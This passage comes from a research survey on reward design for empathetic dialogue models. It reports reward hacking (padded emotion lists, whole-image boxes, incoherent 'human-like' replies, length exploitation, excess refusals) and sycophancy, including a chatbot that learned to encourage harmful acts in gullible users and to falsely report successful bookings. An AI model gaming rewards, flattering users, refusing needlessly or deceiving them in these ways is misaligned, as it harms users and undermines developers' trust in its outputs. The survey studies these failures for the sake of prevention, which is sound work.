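- CLIP, a model that compares images with text, gives 1 if the description of the picture matches the frames well enough and 0 otherwise.
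- A text-similarity model compares the emotion description with a reference.
- A judge model compares the account of the situation, the support strategy and the final reply with references, using three differently worded prompts and averaging the results.

Training begins with rewards for format and the final reply only. After that, an output in the wrong format gets 0, and any other output gets

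R = (visual + emotion + situation) / 3 × strategy × reply

In the FACES formula, a high score on one of the three measures of understanding can make up for a low score on another, but the strategy and reply scores each multiply the total. Suppose one output scores 0.9 on everything except the reply, which scores 0.1, and a second output scores 0.6 on everything. An ordinary average of the five scores would give the first output 0.74 and the second 0.6. The FACES formula gives the first 0.08 and the second 0.22.

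Ren and colleagues tested several rules on the same 1,829 outputs and examined the top quarter under each one. They defined a critical failure as an output whose strategy or reply score fell in the bottom quarter.

| Rule | Average strategy score | Average reply score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five scores | 0.325 | 0.328 | 2.4% |
| Geometric mean | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0% |
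| Lowest of the five scores | 0.314 | 0.311 | 0% |
| FACES formula | 0.343 | 0.346 | 0% |

Ranking by the ordinary average put 11 failures in the top 457 outputs, while ranking by the other rules put none there. Dropping the average therefore did more to exclude failures than the choice of formula to replace it. The test is also somewhat circular, because it defines failure with the same two scores that the FACES formula multiplies.

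A comparison within groups is more relevant to GRPO. A critical failure received the highest advantage in 14.9% of groups with the ordinary average and in 11.1% with the FACES formula. The product helps less here because, even when every output for a prompt is poor, one of them still receives the highest advantage.

Like EchoChat, FACES gives separate credit to each part of the output. It also reduces positive credit when the output as a whole is poor, multiplying it by

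0.1 + 0.9 × (this output's reward / the best reward in the group)

If an output's reward is 0.1 and the best output's is 0.4, a good description of the picture in the lower-reward output keeps 32.5% of its positive credit, while negative credit is unchanged. This is gentler than EchoChat's gates because the model can still learn a little from the useful parts of a bad output.

When the scores were no longer multiplied together, the difference between the model's empathy scores and those of the reference replies increased from 0.364 to 0.406. Removing separate credit increased it to 0.490, so assigning credit to the right part mattered more on this measure.

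Three annotators compared FACES with FIRES, an earlier system, on 450 test conversations and preferred FACES in 75.3% of them and FIRES in 14.0%. On 300 conversations from *Friends*, the figures were 70.3% and 14.7%. The annotators saw only the first 15 words of each reply. This removes any advantage from length but could also hide a bad ending. As with EchoChat, people didn't rate a version without the combination rule.

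The automatic evaluation judge matched the annotators' choice in 74.7% of the 450 conversations and 71.7% of the 300. After allowing for chance, agreement was modest (kappa of 0.32 and 0.44). The reward used in training did better in a separate check, where it had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of overall quality on 150 outputs. It required a lot of computation, and training took 2.45 times as many GPU hours as FIRES.

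FACES also shows how a product of rewards can miss an error. In one scene a woman holds a photograph, but the model mistakes it for a phone and replies as if she is showing something on the screen. A wrong description can lower the average for understanding by at most a third, because the other two scores in that average can still be perfect. Even the CLIP score might not drop, since it measures general resemblance and a hand holding a phone looks much like a hand holding a photograph.

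### Choosing between a sum, a product, a gate and a limit

A weighted sum suits qualities that can reasonably make up for one another, such as brevity and fluency. It also lets the model learn from replies that are good in only one respect, which is useful early in training. Designers should measure how widely each reward varies and how much the rewards overlap before relying on the weights.

Multiplying rewards suits two or three graded qualities that a reply can't do without. OpenAI's safe-completions method multiplies helpfulness by safety, and the companion-model project Echo-N1 also multiplies its rewards. The product shrinks quickly as designers add factors. Five scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.33, and a single mistaken zero makes the whole product zero. FACES reduces this risk by averaging its three scores for understanding before multiplying.

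A gate is useful when failure at one step makes the next score meaningless, as when a model plans support for a feeling the user doesn't have. The gate needs a reliable check, preferably against a record. If only a judge is available, designers can let a failed reply keep part of its credit, or wait until the model has learned the basic task, as EmotionThinker does with its reasoning reward. The gate must also use the original scores, because normalised scores show only how a reply compares with others in its group, not whether it is good enough.

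A limit is best when designers can say how often they will tolerate a failure, for example a wrong crisis-line number in no more than 1% of replies. Safe RLHF-V's adjustable penalty for harm is an example. Girgis and colleagues adapt the idea to GRPO and recommend normalising each reward before combining them. Otherwise, raising one penalty changes the spread of the total, and so the influence of every other reward. They tested this on a simple grid game, simulated driving and maths, so its value for conversation is still uncertain.

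These rules can be combined. For the photograph of the mole, a designer could reward warmth only when the reply is accurate, add a small reward for brevity, and limit how often the model fails to recommend a doctor when one is needed. The accuracy gate would need the most testing. If the judge marked "A photo can't rule out melanoma" as inaccurate because it sounds alarming, an honest reply would earn no reward for warmth, however kindly it was phrased.

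## How training exploits a flawed reward

Before training, developers can test a judge by checking its scores on a set of existing replies. A judge that does well on this test can still make a bad reward, because training generates new replies and reinforces whichever ones the judge scores highest, including any it scores highly by mistake.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Joar Skalse and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when true quality falls as the reward rises. Others also use it when quality merely fails to improve. Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

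*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a multimodal model that names emotions in its own words and is rewarded for how well they match a reference list. The scoring ignored synonyms, so a longer list had a better chance of a match with little penalty. The model began to produce long lists of emotions, and its developers added a penalty for length. In a cruder exploit, some image models that locate objects by drawing boxes have learned to draw one around the entire picture, which Wang and colleagues explain as a way to inflate the hit rate.

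### Why an accuracy test misses the errors

Suppose a judge badly overrates one reply in 1,000, perhaps because of an odd turn of phrase. A test on 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing no such error. Training that samples eight replies for each of 10,000 prompts will include about 80 overrated replies.

If the judge scores seven replies in a group at 0.5 and overrates the eighth at 1, GRPO gives the overrated reply an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. The update makes similar replies more common, so later groups contain more of them. The judge's test accuracy stays the same throughout training because the test replies date from before it began.

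Early in training, a higher score usually means a better reply. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of reply that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised against an imperfect reward model and found that quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, could eventually fall. This also happened with best-of-n sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the model's weights. The problem therefore comes from selecting strongly for a flawed score, whether through reinforcement learning or another method.

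### An experiment with images

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The main task pairs an image with a request that the model should either answer or refuse. A larger language model labeled each request harmless, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference reply to it. The Qwen3-VL models first learned from example replies, most of them helpful answers, and then trained with GRPO on eight replies per prompt.

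The team compared three rewards. The outcome-only reward searches the reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and scores the decision according to the risk category. Any other reply counts as an answer, whatever it contains. The answer-aware reward changes the decision scores and compares the reply with the reference.

| Request | Outcome-only: refuse / answer | Answer-aware: refuse / answer |
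|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 / −3.0 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 / +0.5 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

Apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, the answer-aware reward is

R = 0.5 × decision score + 3 × √(share of the reference's words found in the reply)

A reply that contains a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5 of the 3 available points. The evidence-aware reward also compares the reply with a list, made beforehand by a model, of about 19 things visible in the picture. The reply gains up to 0.75 points for mentioning things on the list and loses up to 1.6 points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference.

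After training, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged every reply using the image, risk category and reference. The reward hacking rate is the share of replies it classified as hacking, such as needless refusals and generic answers. Yao and colleagues also define a newly rewarded failure rate, which is the same share calculated only over replies that received a higher training reward than the fine-tuned model's reply to the same request.

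Suppose 30 of 100 replies after training are hacking, a rate of 30%. The new reply scores higher than the old one in 60 cases, and 24 of those are hacking, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 40%. The reward has risen disproportionately on bad replies. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in both their smallest and largest models, with both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, and concluded that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The measure does not quite establish that, because if the fine-tuned model had already refused 20 of those 24 requests, training might only have made old refusals score better. Counting the requests that the model handled well before training and badly afterwards would show whether training created failures.

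The table gives the reward hacking rate on 320 requests that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and the answer-aware reward, which checks the answer, helped at every size. With the outcome-only reward, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters made almost no difference. Qwen3-VL-235B scored each model's replies before and after reinforcement learning, and the 32B model trained with the outcome-only reward did worse than before on 54.9% of requests. With the answer-aware reward, its average score improved but 26.4% of its replies still got worse, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

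### Refusals, templates and invented evidence

Yao and colleagues blame excess refusal on the uneven scores. Under the outcome-only reward, answering a risky request scores 6 points less than refusing it, while refusing a harmless request scores 3 points less than answering it. A policy that maximised its expected score would refuse whenever the chance that a request was risky exceeded one in three. GRPO normalises the rewards for each prompt separately, which removes most of the difference between a gap of 6 and a gap of 3. However, this doesn't change the direction of the incentive, so the policy still learns to refuse ambiguous requests.

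The length penalty probably contributed to the bad replies too. The reward subtracts 0.01 points per word and adds 0.1 if a reply has more than five words. If all eight replies to a harmless request count as answers, they get the same score for the decision, and their rewards differ almost entirely because of length. A six-word answer scores 1.54 and a 60-word answer scores 1.00, even if only the longer one helps. GRPO then turns that difference into a full-sized advantage. The answer-aware reward counteracts this by adding points for words from the reference.

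Hacking was more common when Yao and colleagues added ambiguous requests to both the training and test data. With the 2B model, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware one. The difficulty of these requests may well have played a part, since the test data changed too and the rate rose even under the answer-aware reward, which favours answering them. Yao and colleagues consider difficulty an unlikely explanation and attribute the increase to the reward.

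Fixed templates are an extreme form of the same problem. To provoke them, Yao and colleagues built a separate reward that gives 5 points for exactly "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and subtracts a point for most other replies. They used it to compare GRPO with RLOO, which measures each reply against the average of the others, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping. GRPO's hacking rate was 48–53% across the 2B, 4B and 8B models, and RLOO's was 67–68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B.

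These results may reflect how fast each algorithm learns more than how well it resists a bad reward. If one reply in a group of eight uses the winning phrase and the rest score −1, GRPO gives that reply an advantage of 2.65. Standard RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives it 6. In the 2B runs, RLOO also reached high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. An algorithm that learns a bad reward slowly does less damage in the same number of steps, but it might also learn a good reward slowly.

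Invented evidence is harder to spot because the final answer may be correct. Yao and colleagues give the example of a reply that reads the right answer off a chart but supports it with details that aren't in the chart. The keyword check offers little protection because it gives the same credit to "The man hands the knife to the child" and "The child hands the knife to the man", which use the same words. It also deducts points for true details that aren't on its list. The hacking rate may also miss some of these cases, because the judge's instructions list refusals and generic answers as signs of hacking, but not invented evidence.

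### Does a better verifier make visual evidence useful?

Yao and colleagues argue that rewarding visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. The keyword check made hacking slightly more common at every model size. Each difference was only 7 to 11 of the 320 replies, which is suggestive, but the increase at every size is more persuasive. When Qwen3-VL-235B was used instead to check whether the image supported the reply, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

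Yao and colleagues present this as the same change with a different verifier, but they tested the keyword check on safety requests and the model-based check on charts, where hacking was much rarer before the change. Only the keyword check penalises unlisted words. On the charts, Qwen3-VL-235B supplied part of the reward and then judged the outcome, a weakness shared with MultiMood, where GPT-4o had both roles. A fair comparison would run both checks on the same requests and use a different model, or people, to judge the results.

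The charts show the risk of rewarding appearance. When the reward covered only the format of the reply, the reward grew 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

### Echo-N1 and the reward model that won its test

Zhang and colleagues at NatureSelect, a start-up that develops AI companions, built Echo-N1, a text-only companion model with 32 billion parameters. They compared how well reward models performed on held-out data with what happened when they used those reward models in training.

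Echo-N1 trains its policy on the sum of two rewards, one for empathy and one for human-likeness. For empathy, a judge model infers what the user would want, compares the reply with a reference reply, and awards 1 if the new reply is better and 0 otherwise. The references are Gemini 2.5 Pro replies that had scored 3 out of 5, so the policy can realistically beat them. For human-likeness, another judge awards 1 if it classifies the reply as human-written.

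The multiplication in Echo-N1 belongs to the training of the empathy judge:

judge's reward = quality of its reasoning × correctness of its verdict

The judge's reward multiplies a reasoning score between 0 and 1 by a verdict score, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Good reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict therefore earns nothing. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reasoning score, the judge's reward rose quickly and levelled off, but its accuracy on held-out data then declined.

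The human-likeness reward was easy to exploit. When the team used general language models as judges, the reward kept rising while the policy's output became stranger. One reply told a socially anxious user that they were a hero and a light, then trailed off into "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified this reply as human with 95% confidence and attributed the repetition to overflowing emotion.

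The team then trained its own judges and tested them on ordinary replies and on a set of these hacked ones.

| Human-likeness judge | Ordinary replies | Hacked replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Reads the conversation too | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge without context led to severe hacking in training, as the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation. The team considered only the judge with context usable, even though the judge without context had scored better on both tests, and far better on the hacked replies. Those replies came from earlier exploits, so they didn't cover the weakness that the policy exploited in this training.

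The same thing happened with empathy. Zhang and colleagues took the data they had used for their own empathy judge and fine-tuned WorldPM-72B on it. WorldPM is a scalar reward model, which gives each reply a number without any written reasoning. It was right on 98.0% of held-out preferences, compared with 93.3% for the judge. On pairs with replies from an unfamiliar model, WorldPM scored 78.3% and the judge 69.0%. The judge's test was stricter because it had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders, but a developer looking only at these figures would have no reason to reject WorldPM.

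In training, replies grew longer within a few steps until they hit the maximum length. The preferred replies in the data had usually been longer than the rejected ones, and the reward model, WorldPM, had learned to favour length regardless of quality. Favouring length raises a reward model's score on a held-out test with the same bias, and a program that only counted words could also score well on it.

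### How references and yes-or-no scores helped

Comparing each reply with a reference delayed reward hacking. Training on WorldPM's raw scores led to hacking after about 3,000 samples, while training on its estimate of the probability that a reply beats the reference led to hacking after about 4,000. Converting that probability to a yes or no delayed hacking further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reference keeps the policy close to useful replies and that a yes-or-no verdict resembles the way people compare answers.

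The arithmetic of GRPO may be another reason. For example, four replies, each longer than the last, might score 2, 3, 4 and 5 points above the reference under the reward model.

| Lead over the reference | Advantage from raw score | Probability of winning | Advantage from probability | Advantage from yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.34 | 0.881 | −1.63 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.953 | +0.01 | 0 |
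| 4 | +0.45 | 0.982 | +0.68 | 0 |
| 5 | +1.34 | 0.993 | +0.94 | 0 |

The raw score keeps pushing the policy towards longer replies even when the probability has almost reached its ceiling, because GRPO divides by the small spread that remains. With yes-or-no scores, this pressure stops once all four replies beat the reference, because their scores tie. Until then, padding can turn a no into a yes, which may be why hacking was delayed but not eliminated.

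The empathy judge produced steady progress without a jump in reward. It is unclear which feature contributed most to its success, because the judge combined written reasoning, references and yes-or-no scores, and the team used it together with the human-likeness reward.

Echo-N1 improved greatly at what its two rewards described, but neither reward measures whether a reply is true. The model succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated emotional conversations, while the original Qwen3-32B failed all 30. On the team's test of recall, consistency and common sense, however, it scored 34.6, down from the original's 45.5. Supervised fine-tuning caused that drop, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of it.

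### Which defences have evidence behind them

Better verification has the most direct evidence from multimodal models. The answer-aware reward cut hacking by 24% to 50% in Yao and colleagues' models, depending on their size. A stronger judge may also help. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a text-only model learned to score well with a small judge by using long monologues, repeated reassurance, needless questions and even several possible replies in brackets. Adding a reward based on length led to new tricks. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers never trained a policy against that judge, so they don't know which weaknesses it would have learned to exploit.

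Developers who can't fix every error in a reward should start with those a model can exploit on every question. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network to multiply single digits, using a checker that accepted some wrong answers. The checker accepted one wrong answer on every question and others on one question each. The researchers compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of errors. Removing the universal error left the network with 98.7% true accuracy, and removing the scattered ones left it with 90.9%. With a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

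Training favors universal errors, which the reward accepts on every question, because all the questions share the same weights. Rewarding such an error on one question makes it more likely on the others, where it earns a reward again. If the reward accepts an error on only one question, training on the others makes that error less likely. In emotional dialogue, "I'm here for you" could be a universal error if a judge accepts it in every conversation. This example extrapolates from a multiplication network with about 100,000 parameters, though the mechanism doesn't depend on multiplication.

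Retraining the reward model on replies that fool it also works, at least in text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to search for such replies and added them to the training data. The resulting reward models were harder to hack and produced better policies. In earlier work, averaging or otherwise combining several reward models had only slowed hacking. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that a heavily retrained reward model did worse than the original on a standard test but still led to a better policy, the reverse of what happened with Echo-N1.

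The judge has to be retrained continually as the policy changes, which is expensive and requires outside evidence about which replies are good. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a judge that learn only from each other can settle on shared shortcuts, and they recommend continuing to use human preferences.

A KL penalty can prevent a collapse, but how much it helps depends on how bad the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small text-only models on school maths problems. One reward checked answers with an exact rule, and the other came from a small judge model that was given the correct answer. The figures below are true accuracy on new problems.

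| Training | Exact rule, 0.5B / 1.5B | Judge model, 0.5B / 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% / 37.5% | 3.0% / 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% / 72.9% | 20.7% / 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% / 72.4% | 24.2% / 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% / 75.7% | 41.0% / 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the judge's reward destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. Policies got undeserved rewards from the judge by producing piles of brackets and made-up formatting tags, even though the judge had access to the right answer. Adding the KL penalty preserved most of the larger model's potential gains. When the exact rule supplied the reward instead, the penalty had no benefit and held back the smaller model.

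The gradient penalty did better in all four cases. It subtracts an amount that grows with the gradient, which measures how sharply the average reward changes when the model's weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often found at narrow peaks in the reward, where one peculiar format earns full marks and a small variation earns far less. They acknowledge that the method could favour an error that scores highly across a broad range of replies. Flattery might be one such error, since a judge that overrates it would probably overrate it in many wordings.

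*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge. Yao and colleagues used a KL penalty in their GRPO runs and still saw extensive reward hacking. A strong penalty can also preserve mistakes the model had before training. In one of Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, a strong penalty prevented training from suppressing those mistakes, which lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

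Early stopping depends on noticing when quality starts to fall, which can't be seen in the reward but can be seen in other signals. WorldPM's failure was visible in reply length, and Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient grow as hacking began. Wang and colleagues list further warning signs inside the network, including a sudden drop in activity in its final layer. Early stopping has less direct evidence behind it as a defence than improving the reward does, and losses may be easy to overlook. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder maths without restraint, its accuracy on the most difficult fifth of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Stopping at step 250 would have kept the gain on the difficult questions, but only someone measuring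 them separately would have known to stop there.

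## When comforting a distressed user conflicts with honesty

A recently widowed man is talking to a voice assistant. He says unsteadily, "I've stopped taking my blood thinners. My wife always sorted my pills and I can't face it. A few weeks off won't hurt, will it?" It might, because stopping blood thinners can lead to a stroke. The model could give any of these replies:

- **False reassurance:** "Of course it won't. You've been through so much, so be gentle with yourself."
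- **Cold correction:** "That is incorrect. Stopping can cause a stroke. Contact your doctor."
- **Kind and accurate:** "I'm so sorry about your wife. No wonder the pills are hard to face. But stopping them can raise your risk of a stroke, so please ring your doctor or pharmacist today."

The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. Mood is how the user feels just after the reply, and approval is the chance that he clicks thumbs-up.

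| Reply | Mood | Approval | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cold correction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kind and accurate | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

The false reassurance scores highest on both mood and approval. It scores lowest on facts, where the other two replies are tied. Averaging the mood and factual scores puts the kind reply first at 0.8, followed by the cold correction at 0.6 and the false reassurance at 0.4. This works because a pharmacist could say which answer is right. If the user had asked whether he had been a bad husband, there would be no correct answer to score against, and the designers might have only mood and approval to go on.

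### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher at Oxford used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, to make five text models warmer. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to imitate the new replies, then compared each warm model with its original.

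| Task | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 percentage points |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories (MASK) | 5.4 percentage points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 percentage points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after the team controlled for task and model. The average relative increase was 60.3%. This figure is much larger because a rise from 5% to 10%, for example, is only five percentage points but doubles the number of errors. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the averages in its results. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), reports the range as 10 to 30 per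 cent more mistakes, which is a relative increase.

The team then added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened from 7.43 to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. It was 12.1 points higher when the user also made an emotional remark.

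As the main control, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the five models on the same conversations with blunt, neutral replies. These "cold" models had error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals. The warm models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points.

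In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control missing from the Oxford study by training models on a larger collection of the same kind (15,870 conversations) with the replies unchanged. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, except in the last row, which shows the share of honest answers under pressure to mislead.

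| Test | Before training | Replies unchanged | Replies made warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| TriviaQA | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| MedQA | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| MASK | 50% | 34% | 42% |

Most of the damage occurred without any added warmth. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which trained on such conversations and lost little accuracy. The difference may arise because GPT-4o rewrote the cold replies, whereas the unchanged ones came straight from an older ChatGPT. The teams also scored some tests differently. Shi and colleagues counted a trivia answer as correct only if it matched the reference wording, so a chattier answer could be marked wrong without being false.

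Their explanation, a mismatch in the training data, could explain the general loss of accuracy, but it doesn't obviously explain why the gap grows when the user is sad. However, in Shi and colleagues' own tests with emotional remarks, honesty under pressure improved in all six model versions, while medical reasoning got worse in five. The original Llama fell from 43% to 29% on medical reasoning, partly because it sometimes answered a distressed person's medical question with crisis resources.

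The Oxford team also tested prompts. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm lowered its trivia accuracy to 62.0%, from 73.2% with a prompt for plain, direct answers. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional subjects gave 74.6%, but it made the model too sparing with sympathy. Its empathy score on counselling questions was 3.35 out of 5, compared with 3.67 with the plain prompt.

Applying any of this to multimodal reinforcement learning is an inference. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, with a reward centred on empathy. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell. The experiment was a single run on one model. Shi and colleagues recommend that future work reward empathy and correctness together.

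### Criticism that models withhold

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied questions that have no answer key. They gave seven text models the same Reddit posts in two ways. First they asked the models to assess "the narrator", wording the request five ways and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent the post alone, as if the user had written it.

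In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury towards a conviction. The model called this highly unethical when the juror was someone other than the user. When the user was the juror, it only suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When it also had a note that the user had been feeling sad, it described the juror's satisfaction as understandable.

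Across 200 posts about personal conflicts, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama-3.3-70B) of their critical judgments when they replied to the user. Their replies were seldom more critical than their judgments. Notes about the user's recent emotions widened the gap between judgments and replies by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness and 10.3 for distress.

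The gap without emotion arises partly because the first version of the prompt asked for a verdict and the second didn't. A tactful friend might not volunteer one either. The increases for loneliness and distress are stronger evidence, because those comparisons used the same post with and without the note. But joy also widened the gap, by 7.8 points, so much of the effect seems to come from mentioning any emotion.

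When given 400 posts that expressed unpopular opinions, the models often avoided taking a position. If GPT-4o had disagreed with an opinion in its independent assessment, adding a note that the user was distressed raised its rate of taking no stance by 57.9 points. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy. A model would do this to the widower if it talked gently about his grief and never mentioned the pills.

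How the emotion is conveyed can also matter. Claude's responses changed little when the emotion appeared in a background note, but when users described their own distress in the conversation, it withheld 16 points more of its criticism. These tests were run on finished models, so they don't show which part of training caused the behaviour.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences train a reward model. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is

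new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the price of moving away from the reference model. Take the mood scores for the widower, 0.8 for the false reassurance and 0.6 for the kind, accurate reply. Suppose the reference model gives the first 20% of the time and the second 80%, and β is 0.1. The false reassurance gains a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, relative to the accurate reply. Its odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the trained model gives it 65% of the time. With β at 0.05, the figure is 93%.

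For a light push, the change is roughly

change in agreement ≈ p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

where p is how often the reference model agrees. Agreement therefore rises if agreeing replies earn more on average, even when the difference is small. If the reference model never agrees, p is zero and there is nothing to amplify. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can reverse the direction that the averages predict.

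A mood score can create the difference directly. Human raters may choose the reply that feels more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are the worst problem when users rate replies to their own messages, as with a thumbs-up button. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve users' well-being, adds that labels rewarding affirmation teach models to confuse emotional support with endorsement.

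Shapira and colleagues then measured the difference in public reward models. For each text question containing a user's false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When they chose the highest-scoring of several new replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, which matches the theory. Because the reward favoured the truth on many questions, a developer who looked only at the average over all questions could miss the large group where it favoured the mistake.

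### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained text models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual replies labelled good or bad. They repeatedly collected ratings of the latest model's replies and retrained it on them.

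In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Llama-3-8B behaved well at first but within a few rounds learned to encourage violence, theft and substance abuse. In another setting, a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

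In the next experiment, only some of the therapy users were susceptible. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Because the simulated users followed instructions that made them exploitable, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such replies.

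Attempts to prevent this had limited success. Adding safety examples did little for the therapy chatbot, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of booking. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same as before training because the tests didn't include the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

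OpenAI later had trouble with approval ratings in a deployed product. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

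The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As in the example of the mole, a flattering reply can then earn a higher total reward because users approve of it, even if the main reward still scores a candid one higher.

OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to launch. The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. OpenAI doesn't report the reward weights or any results without the approval reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from that reward alone.

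### When the model can't tell who wants validation

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users' wishes are hidden in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, in RLVER's simulated conversations, where the user's final mood is the reward. They varied only the share of users who privately wanted validation, from none to half. They then gave the trained models 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, in half of which Reddit users had judged the poster at fault.

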